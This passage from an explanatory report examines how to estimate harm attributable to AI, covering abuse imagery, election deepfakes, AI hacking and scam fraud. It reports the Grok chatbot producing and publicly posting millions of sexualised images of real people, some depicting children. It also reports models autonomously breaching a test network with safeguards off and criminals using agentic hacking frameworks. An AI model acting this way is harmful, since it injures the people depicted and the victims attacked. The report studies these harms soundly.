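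They then used the index to explain why homicide had risen sharply among young Black men in the late 1980s when, as Chicago Booth's *How Bad Was Crack Cocaine?* reports, the rate for Black men aged 25 and over hardly changed. The index explained much of the rise among the young, as well as a more moderate increase in problems at birth, such as low birth weight. The reasoning was not circular because the index's five signs did not include homicides or births.

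The index stayed high through the 1990s while the harm faded. Fryer and colleagues suggest that users, their behaviour and the crack market had changed. They also conclude that crack's greatest harms came more from violence connected with prohibition (which corresponds to Goldstein's systemic route) than from drug use itself. The abstract of the 2013 published version, *Measuring Crack Cocaine and Its Impact*, repeats the other main findings but leaves out this conclusion.

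The harm done by a given amount of crack changed this much within a decade, and the harm done by a given amount of AI use could change too. Researchers who estimated what share of AI-involved fraud was attributable to AI in one year couldn't safely apply that estimate to later years.

### OxyContin and the shift to heroin

In August 2010, a new version of the prescription opioid OxyContin replaced the old one. According to Penn LDI's *Opioid Epidemic*, the new pills were difficult to crush or dissolve, which made them harder to inhale or inject. *Does Opioid Use Deterrence Increase Heroin Deaths?* reports that heroin overdose deaths then tripled by 2013, to more than 8,200 a year.

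The timing alone couldn't show that the new pill was responsible, since heroin might have become cheaper or easier to find in the same years. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) therefore compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. If people were switching from OxyContin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse had been most common. They did, and the gap between high-misuse and low-misuse states opened immediately after the new pill arrived.

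This is a difference-in-differences comparison, so cheaper heroin could explain the gap only if its price fell more in the states with more OxyContin misuse. If some people in the other states also switched from OxyContin to heroin, the gap understates the new pill's effect on heroin deaths. The same approach might work for scams if one chatbot suddenly became unavailable and some gangs had relied on it more than others.

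Measuring only OxyContin misuse could overstate the new pill's success. Alpert and colleagues found less evidence that total opioid deaths had fallen in the states with the most misuse, possibly because people had moved to heroin and other opioids, including fentanyl. A Cato Institute research brief describes heroin deaths replacing opioid deaths one for one, which would mean that the change saved no lives overall in the period studied.

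Heroin deaths later fell by three-quarters, from 16,085 in 2017 to 4,071 in 2023. Over the same years, deaths involving fentanyl rose from 27,542 to 73,297, according to Garnett and colleagues. Better recording may explain a little of that rise, but anyone who counted only heroin deaths would have missed the worst part of the epidemic.

Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pill might still lead fewer people to start misusing opioids. That benefit would take years to appear in death records, and illicit fentanyl was already spreading through the American market in 2013 and 2014.

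## Other harms: abuse images, election deepfakes and hacking

The use of AI is easier to observe in some other harms than in fraud. A scam victim may never learn whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages, but a generated image or video is evidence that someone used AI. It can still be hard to tell how much harm the image or video did.

### Child sexual abuse images

American companies and members of the public report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC counted 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding suspected abuse images in data for training its models, so most of the increase from 2024 didn't come from newly made images.

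Amazon found them with software that compared each file's hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) with the hashes of known abuse images of real victims, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the nearly half a million AI-related reports, and it said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon set up this reporting channel in 2024 and told NCMEC then that it wouldn't have enough information to make the reports actionable.

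Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, which is 2% of the other CyberTipline reports that year and still at least six times as many as in 2024. They include more than 30,000 reports of users trying to generate abuse images, more than 12,000 of abuse images in training data, and more than 7,000 of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images. NCMEC also counts chats and other activity in which AI was somehow connected to the exploitation, so its count is nearly as broad as IC3's count of complaints that mention AI.

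The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, counts material that its own analysts have assessed. It found 8,029 realistic AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports that contained such material. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the number of videos, which can be subtracted from the total to get the number of still images.

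| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,440 | 265 times as many |
| AI still images | about 7,030 | about 4,590 | −35% |
| All confirmed reports of abuse images | 291,730 | 312,030 | +7% |

AI abuse material rose by 14%, by 154% or, for videos, by more than 26,000%, depending on what is counted. AI still images seem to have fallen by about a third, perhaps because offenders switched to video or because analysts mistook more of the newest images for photographs. AI images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF acted on, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. About 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 23% of AI images and 15% of other images.

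In the first half of 2026, children in the UK used a service called Report Remove to make 420 reports of nude or sexual images that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may involve ordinary photo editing instead of AI. Reports may also have risen because more children had heard of the service.

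When an analyst correctly identifies a realistic video as AI-generated, the video almost certainly would not exist without AI. The amount of harm is much less certain. It can't be judged from the number of images, because one offender may keep a thousand images of a single child on a laptop while another makes one image that spreads through the child's whole school. We also don't know what the people who view this material would otherwise have done. Some might have looked for photographs of real abuse, and others might not have looked for anything. Even if generated images only replaced photographs, they could still harm real children, because the IWF often sees new AI-generated images of well-known victims.

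### Sexual deepfakes and Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in real photographs or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, also estimated how many sexualised images Grok had generated, including those of men and children. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had generated over 11 days and used AI to help classify them. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in total. Engadget's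 *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that an estimated 23,000 of these showed children.

Sampling error is about 1% for the estimate of 3 million and about 20% for the 23,000, which must be based on roughly 100 sampled images. The definition of "sexualized" matters more than either error, because CCDH included people in swimwear and underwear. CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images may show invented people, or users who uploaded photos of themselves. Yet OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

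Nobody disputes that Grok made the images. Some users would probably have used another "undressing" app if Grok had refused, so fewer images are attributable to Grok than to AI in general. But Grok posted its images publicly, where victims' friends and employers could see them, which another app might not have done.

CCDH's estimate also doesn't show how many people were victims. The 3 million images could depict millions of people or a much smaller number of celebrities whom many users targeted. Researchers could ask a random sample of adults whether anyone had made a sexual deepfake of them, but many victims wouldn't know. If victims are rare, a few mistaken answers would also inflate the survey's estimate, as they do in surveys of fraud.

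### Election deepfakes

Many people expected AI to flood voters with misinformation in the 2024 elections. Afterwards, Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, whose work on marginal risk appears earlier, studied 78 cases from a WIRED project that tracked known uses of AI in elections around the world. For each case, they identified what AI had contributed and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their analysis as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

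In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, Schneier quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's main findings that half of the uses of AI weren't deceptive and that the deceptive content was cheap to reproduce without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that looking at why people want misinformation is more useful than looking at how much of it others can supply.

Unlike most counts of deepfakes, their method directly addresses what would have happened without AI, but it considers each fake separately. If a fake costs $200 without AI and $1 with it, a campaign could afford one either way, but someone who wanted 500 different fakes might only be able to afford them with AI. The WIRED list also leaves out any deepfakes that nobody recognised as fake.

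The best-known American election deepfake was a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice. PolitiFact reports that a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The call involved AI but may not be attributable to it, because a good impressionist could presumably have made the same recording. PolitiFact also cites Schneier's view that AI did not drive two of the major false stories before the vote, about pet-eating and the federal response to hurricanes. Another researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes did seem effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

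Later research gives more reasons to separate the quality of a fake from its influence. Work from 2025 suggests that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, partly to limit legal and reputational risks, and that social context limits how far a deepfake spreads. But the 2026 experiments in which AI out-persuaded human experts suggest that a conversation with a chatbot may be a bigger concern than a fake video. Those experiments measured how AI changed the opinions of people it conversed with, not how many voters have such conversations or change their vote afterwards.

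The number of views is an especially poor guide to how many votes a deepfake changes. Researchers can often count views, but they can't look up how anyone voted. Suppose 4 million people watch a deepfake a total of 10 million times, and 2 million of them can vote in the election. If 90% of those voters have already made up their minds, 200,000 are open to persuasion. If the video sways 1% of them, it changes 2,000 votes. If a misleading cut of a genuine video would have changed 1,500 votes, AI accounts for the other 500.

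### Hacking tests and real attacks

With hacking, the evidence about what AI can do is much stronger than the evidence about the damage it has done. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network had strong security controls and, unlike the institute's earlier ones, no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports how three OpenAI models did:

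| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

The models worked without human help and built or repaired some of their own tools. Progress was very fast. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model had first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

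Twelve successes in 12 runs make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network under these conditions. But the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real-world damage also depends on how many attackers get access to such a model, whom they attack, and whether someone stops them before they steal or break anything.

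Evidence from real attacks was still changing that autumn. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but cyberattacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

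These statements can all be true, since some of the AI-assisted attacks may have replaced manual ones. The new attacks may also have taken a few weeks to show up in the agency's evidence.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models run hacking tools by themselves and were originally meant for security testing. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. But the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so they could still cause a lot of additional harm through the sheer number of attacks.

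The frameworks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect. Suppose defenders notice 80% of AI-assisted attacks and 40% of the others. If AI assists 20% of all attacks, it will appear in a third of the attacks they notice. Stealthier frameworks could then make AI-assisted attacks appear to decline while they were becoming more common. Martin doesn't give the number of attacks or estimate losses, so the NCSC's warning is good evidence that criminals use AI but doesn't support a percentage like the 80% in the withdrawn ransomware paper.

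### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had technical failures within a week in mid-November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), lists the main ones. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. On 13 November, a malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems on 17 November.

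People soon suspected that AI or a cyberattack had caused the outages. *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) reports that a friend of the security chief at Salesforce, a software company, asked him whether she should change all her passwords. On 17 November a Fortune headline described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". But the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its own failure to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause.

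A cluster like this is less surprising than it seems. If large organisations together have an average of one newsworthy outage a week, and the outages are unrelated, there is about a one in six chance that at least one week in a year will have five or more.

AI was indirectly connected to the NSA's outage. It had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems had failed to restart after this patching. If nobody would have found the flaws so soon without AI, the outage may be attributable to AI, but as a side effect of defence rather than an attack. The same patches may have prevented break-ins, so the net effect could still be beneficial.

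A cyberattack did breach an unclassified CIA system around this time, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that it was unclear who was responsible, so the breach is no better evidence of an AI attack than the outages are.

### How directly AI's part can be observed

The table orders these harms, with scams for comparison, from those where AI's part is easiest to observe to those where it is hardest.

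| Harm | Evidence of AI's part | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images and sexual deepfakes | The image, or the chatbot's public posts | How many people it harmed, and how badly |
| Election deepfakes | The video or recording, if someone recognises it as fake | Whether it changed any votes |
| AI-assisted hacking | Traces on the victim's systems | Whether the attacker would have got in anyway |
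| Scams by text or email | Usually nothing that the victim can see | Whether the scammer used AI, and whether it mattered |
| Outages caused by urgent patching | Internal records of who found the flaw and which patch failed | Whether someone would have found the flaw as soon without AI |

This order may change. If analysts can no longer tell generated images from photographs, abuse images will become as hard to attribute to AI as scam messages are now.

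## How a credible estimate could be made

Researchers could make a much better estimate of how much fraud AI adds than anyone has so far, mostly from records that police, banks and technology companies already hold. They would first have to choose one specific question, such as how much less Americans would have lost to investment scams in 2026 if offenders had had no generative AI. The answer is L₁ − L₀, where L₁ is the actual loss and L₀ is the loss if offenders had had no generative AI.

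Researchers also have to state what stays the same. In this comparison, scammers keep their scripts and older translation software, and banks and victims keep their own AI. It also matters whether scammers lose AI overnight or never had it, because a gang that never had ChatGPT would probably have hired translators, while one that lost it yesterday has none.

| Design | Data | Who holds the data | Key assumption | Likely failure |
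|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Message logs, seized devices, account records | Police, platforms, AI companies | Examiners can recognise AI use | Too many undecided cases |
| Uneven exposure | Losses by language and type of fraud | Banks, card networks, police | Losses would have grown alike without AI | Another change hits one language harder |
| Interruptions | Hourly or daily scam messages | Platforms, phone companies, AI companies | Scammers can't replace the lost tool | They switch to another model |
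| Offender surveys | Answers from convicted or former scammers | Prisons, probation services, charities | People count honestly | They misunderstand the question |
| Bounds | Results of the other designs | Researchers | The assumed range of uplift contains the truth | The range is too wide to be useful |

### Auditing a random sample

For an audit, researchers would draw 500 recorded scams at random and examine each victim's full message log, any devices police had seized, and the platform's records of the scammer's accounts. Because police seldom get a scammer's devices, AI companies would also have to search their logs for the text the victim received. A match would be close to proof that the scammer used AI, but finding none would be only weak evidence that they hadn't, since they might have used another company's model or run an open model on their own computer.

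If the examiners find AI in 40% of the 500 cases, the standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 44%. For a subgroup of 50 romance scams, the interval would be about 14 points either way. If the examiners can't decide 50 of the 500 cases, the share could lie anywhere in a 10-point range even before sampling error.

To estimate AI's share of the money lost rather than its share of cases, researchers could use a method from financial auditing and make each case's chance of selection proportional to the amount lost. A $500,000 loss would then be 1,000 times as likely to be selected as a $500 loss, and the share of selected cases that involved AI would directly estimate AI's share of losses.

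Japan's National Police Agency (警察庁) has done a small review of this kind for another crime. According to its annual report on cyber threats, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026), police handled 114 cases in 2025 in which someone had used generative AI or other software to sexualise pictures of real children. The agency found that generative AI was involved in 24 of them (21%). A fraud audit would be harder, because a scammer's messages may look the same whether or not AI wrote them.

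Like a drug test on an arrestee, even a perfect audit can show only whether AI was involved, not whether the victim would have paid anyway. Examiners could still collect useful clues by recording which AI model the offender used, which step of the scam it helped with, and what the same gang had used before. Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely identify the model.

### Languages that older software served badly

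Chatbots should help scammers most in languages that older translation tools handled poorly. If AI increases fraud, losses to scams in those languages should have grown faster than losses to scams in English once capable models arrived, and the gap should be largest for scams that depend on text. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) applies the same logic to education, comparing courses where students could easily substitute AI for their own work with courses where they couldn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

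Suppose researchers have these losses for two groups of countries:

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-heavy scams, badly served language | $40 million | $70 million | 75% |
| Text-heavy scams, English | $200 million | $260 million | 30% |
| Card theft, badly served language | $50 million | $60 million | 20% |
| Card theft, English | $300 million | $330 million | 10% |

If text-heavy scams in the first group had grown by 30%, as they did in English, losses would have reached $52 million, which is $18 million less than the actual $70 million. But card theft also grew faster in the first group, by 20% compared with 10% in English, which suggests that something besides AI was raising fraud there. Adjusting for this difference multiplies the expected loss by 1.20/1.10, or about 1.09. The expected loss is then $40 million × 1.30 × 1.09, or about $57 million, and the excess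 falls to $13 million, or 19% of the actual loss.

The card figures have to exclude cards that thieves obtained through phishing, since AI may have helped write the phishing emails. The estimate is too low if AI also increased English scams, because the method measures only the extra growth in scams in the other language. It is too high if gangs switched from English-speaking victims to speakers of the other language.

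Several placebo tests, where AI should have made no difference, could show whether the comparison works:

- Researchers pretend that capable models arrived in 2019. Any "effect" must then have another cause.
- They compare English with a language that older software already translated well, such as Spanish. The gap should be small.
- They look at scams by native speakers against people in their own country, who never faced a language barrier.

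### Has AI opened Japan to phishing?

The best-known claim about language comes from Proofpoint, a US company that sells email security. The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025) reports that Proofpoint counted a record 770 million scam emails in May. Of the 240 million with sender data, 81.4% targeted Japanese speakers. The company says generative AI broke the language barrier. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, a Proofpoint executive likewise says that Japan no longer has that barrier.

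Other reports of the claim also rely on Proofpoint. A Computer Weekly article about the company's growth in Asia quotes another Proofpoint executive describing a "huge spike" in attacks in languages other than English. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites Proofpoint when it calls AI translation a likely factor in the global rise in attempted business email compromise.

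Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing, which collects reports mostly from the public, has a longer series. *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策* (加藤, 2026), a talk by the chair of the council's steering committee, gives the yearly totals.

| Year | Phishing reports in Japan | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,787 | – |
| 2020 | 224,676 | 303% |
| 2021 | 526,504 | 134% |
| 2022 | 968,832 | 84% |
| 2023 | 1,196,390 | 23% |
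| 2024 | 1,718,036 | 44% |
| 2025 | 2,454,297 | 43% |

Phishing reports in Japan grew seventeenfold in the three years to 2022, and nearly all of that growth came before ChatGPT's release. They grew two and a half times in the next three years. Proofpoint itself dates the sharp rise in scam emails to around February 2022. The claim that AI made Japan vulnerable to phishing therefore fails the first placebo test, though AI could still have contributed to the later growth.

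平塚 (2025), a member of the council's secretariat, explains the surge without citing AI as a cause in the talk *フィッシングの現状と対策の最新動向*. Criminals began sending phishing emails in bulk around 2018. The pandemic then moved shopping online, and fraud moved with it, while Japanese companies were slow to adopt checks on whether an email comes from its stated sender.

Proofpoint's *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* offers another explanation for the recent volume. Several Chinese-speaking groups use CoGUI, a ready-made set of phishing tools. The article says that high-volume phishing of Japan "is not new", and Proofpoint described similar campaigns in 2020. The number of emails fell sharply around the Lunar New Year in 2025, as one would expect if many senders were on holiday in China.

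These groups may well use chatbots to improve their Japanese. Japanese and Indian police investigated a group of scammers in India that used generative AI to choose Japanese targets, make fake computer warnings and translate into Japanese. Indian police arrested six people in May 2025. This is good evidence that AI was involved, but it comes from only one group.

Phishing reports fell sharply in February 2026, although chatbots remained available. The council credits action against botnets and hijacked home connections that criminals used to send email. The share of the emails from China dropped from about 70% to 5%. At least in this case, the ability to deliver messages seems to have limited phishing more than the ability to write them did.

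Researchers should also avoid using report counts in place of losses. Japanese phishing reports rose seventeenfold from 2019 to 2022, while losses from credit card fraud rose by 60%, from ¥27.4 billion to ¥43.7 billion. The number of attacks counted by APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, barely grew, from 3.76 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. That number is hard to compare with the Japanese total because the Japanese council counts reports, and one attack can lead to thousands of them. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* adds that email systems now stop many users from forwarding phishing messages to APWG, which lowers the number of reports it receives.

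Switzerland might offer a cleaner test, because people there share banks and national laws but speak different languages. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) predicted that AI would remove the protection that Swiss languages and customs gave against phishing. Comparing bank losses across language regions before and after 2022 could test that prediction.

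### Outages, national blocks and account bans

Researchers can also study what happens when scammers suddenly lose access to a chatbot. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studied programmers this way during Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, comparing users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy with users in other countries. As a placebo test, it repeated the comparison for April 2022, when there was no ban.

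A national block has to apply where the scammers work. Blocking ChatGPT in Italy doesn't affect a scam compound in Myanmar that targets Italians. Compound workers also routinely use VPNs, so even a block in Myanmar might have little effect.

An outage affects users everywhere at once, but many can switch to another model. Suppose that without any chatbot, scam gangs would get 20% fewer replies from potential victims. During an outage of one company's chatbot, 80% of the gangs' workers immediately switch to a competitor that works equally well, so replies fall by 4% (0.20 × 20%). A researcher who assumed the outage had removed AI entirely would understate its effect by a factor of five. If every worker switched this way, the measured effect would be zero however much AI helped.

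If researchers knew that 20% of the workers couldn't switch, they could divide the 4% by 0.20 to get the true effect of 20%. This assumes that those workers benefit from AI as much as the others do. To learn how many switched, AI companies would have to compare scam activity on their services during one another's outages.

Mass account bans are more promising, because the AI company knows which gangs lost access and when. Suppose it has identified 40 gangs and needs a month to review and ban them all. If it handles them in random order, a messaging platform can compare the gangs already banned with those not yet banned. The company should ban gangs causing severe harm first and leave them out of the experiment.

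The outcome has to be one that can change within the length of the interruption. A romance scam can take weeks to reach a payment, so a three-hour outage might reduce messages or replies that day without a visible effect on losses. Monthly totals can hide a large effect. In early March 2026, Microsoft and police disrupted Tycoon2FA, a phishing service. Phishing through the service fell by 15% that month, but almost a third of March's volume came in three days near the start. Over the rest of the month, the daily average was about 40% below February's.

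### Asking offenders without exposing them

Offenders may not admit what they did if an interviewer can connect the answer to them. A *list experiment* lets them answer without admitting anything directly. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups and ask each person only how many statements on a list are true of them. One group's list has four harmless statements, and the other's has the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I used an AI chatbot to write to people I was trying to get money from."

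Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages. If the short list averages 1.9 and the long one 2.3, about 40% of the respondents used AI in this way (2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4), but the researchers don't know which ones.

Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add noise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Asking all 1,000 directly would give a margin of 3 points, and a list experiment would need nearly 17,000 people to match it. Precision improves somewhat with a double list, in which each person answers two lists, one of which includes the sensitive statement, and researchers average the two estimates. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and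 colleagues, 2026) used this design with 1,996 online workers to study hidden AI use, and asked another 504 directly.

Wolter and Laier (2014), in *The Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique in Eliciting Valid Answers*, tried the method on 552 people with criminal convictions in Germany. It gave higher estimates than direct questions for fare dodging, driving without a licence and driving under the influence. They assumed that higher estimates were closer to the truth, as is usual in such studies, but had no record of the true rates. They also advise mixing common and rare harmless statements, because a person for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals that the sensitive one is true.

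*Hidden Topics* (2026) explains that the method assumes the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that people report the total truthfully. Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2019) warn that misunderstanding such questions can produce false positives as well as false negatives.

Office workers can be embarrassed to admit using AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites evidence that people report up to 40% less use for themselves than for others. For scammers, admitting the fraud is the greater danger. Former scam-compound workers have talked openly about using ChatGPT, so researchers may not need a list experiment, which hides individual answers, to survey them. The method would be more useful for convicted scammers who fear new charges. Researchers could also ask scammers whether they had given up on victims when a chatbot was unavailable,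 which would be better evidence of what would happen without AI than whether they had ever used a chatbot.

### How bounds narrow the answer

Even without a good estimate, researchers can work out the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows. Suppose investigators can tell from a country's case files that AI was involved in 10% of scam losses and not involved in 5%, but can't tell for the other 85%. AI could then have been involved in anywhere from 10% to 95% of losses. The share of losses attributable to AI could be anywhere from zero, if AI never changed an outcome, to 95%, if no scam that used it would have worked without it.

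| Evidence | Losses involving AI | Losses attributable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Case files alone | 10% to 95% | 0% to 95% |
| With an audit of 500 cases | 36% to 44% | 0% to 44% |
| With the audit and an uplift of 10% to 50% | 36% to 44% | 3% to 15% |

The last row uses the formula p(RR − 1)/RR. The lower end is 0.36 × 0.10/1.10, or 3%, and the upper end is 0.44 × 0.50/1.50, or 15%.

The range of uplift is the weakest part of the estimate. It assumes that organised gangs already write well, that AI lets them reach somewhat more people, and that the difficulty of moving money limits their gains. If the gangs would otherwise send generic spam, and losses rose in proportion to clicks, the 4.5-fold click rate that Heiding and colleagues measured would raise the upper end from 15% to 34%. Researchers should publish both results so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on this assumption.

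### A worked estimate

These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real country. Suppose people in an English-speaking country lose $1 billion in a year to investment and romance scams. An audit weighted by loss finds that scams using AI account for 40% of that money, or $400 million. The effects of account bans, corrected for gangs that switch to other AI tools, suggest that gangs using AI would take 20% less without it. That is an uplift of 25%, because they take $100 with AI for every $80 they would take without it.

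AI-attributable losses are then $80 million (20% of $400 million), or 8% of the total. With the ranges from the table, they could be from about $33 million to $147 million. The language comparison provides a rough check. It gave 19% for the badly served language, and we would expect a figure above 8% there if AI helps most where scammers used to write worst. If the comparison had given 2%, at least one of the designs would probably be wrong.

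Estimating the net effect also requires knowing how much loss defenders' AI would prevent if offenders had no AI. Losses would then be $920 million, with banks and victims still using AI. Suppose tests of old and new bank systems, with follow-up of the customers, show that this use would be preventing $50 million in losses. With no AI on either side, losses would be $970 million, so AI's net effect is an increase of $30 million. The same country would have $400 million in AI-involved losses, $80 million in AI-attributable losses and a net increase of $30 million.

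### Who might collect the data

An audit needs a reliable list of scams to sample from, and the GAO's recommendations to American agencies would help create one. In October 2025 the FBI said it would explore a shared classification of scam types with the FTC and others. It also said a national strategy would need dedicated funding, more staff and better analytical tools, and that it cannot require other agencies to adopt one definition. In November the FTC said it would review how it fits its major contributors' data into its own categories.

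The GAO cites Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which combines data from government, police and industry. The Australian government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported losses from 2022 to 2023, but this is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Still, collecting data centrally like this would make an audit much easier.

In September 2025 Japan's communications ministry asked industry associations to have email providers strengthen their filters, and to report on progress every three months through August 2026. Researchers who knew when each provider had changed its filters could avoid mistaking better filtering for a decline in scammers' use of AI. Japan's computer emergency response centre also publishes phishing web addresses each month, after a delay of at least three months. These show where the scams were hosted, but not who wrote the messages or how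 much anyone lost.

An audit would intrude far more on privacy. Romance-scam logs can contain intimate photographs and medical details, and seized phones hold messages from people who had nothing to do with the fraud. Searching chatbot logs for a scammer's exact words is less intrusive than reading accounts, but it might require companies to keep everyone's conversations for longer. Researchers could limit the harm by asking victims for consent, working on secure police computers and publishing only totals. Victims who consent may differ from those who refuse, so the team would have to report how many refused and how much those victims had lost.

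The FBI's objection that national estimates would divert money from investigations applies to an audit too. If each case took $10,000 of examiners' time, 500 cases would cost $5 million. That is about 0.6% of the $893 million in AI-related losses that IC3 reported for 2025, but the same money could pay investigators to pursue scammers.
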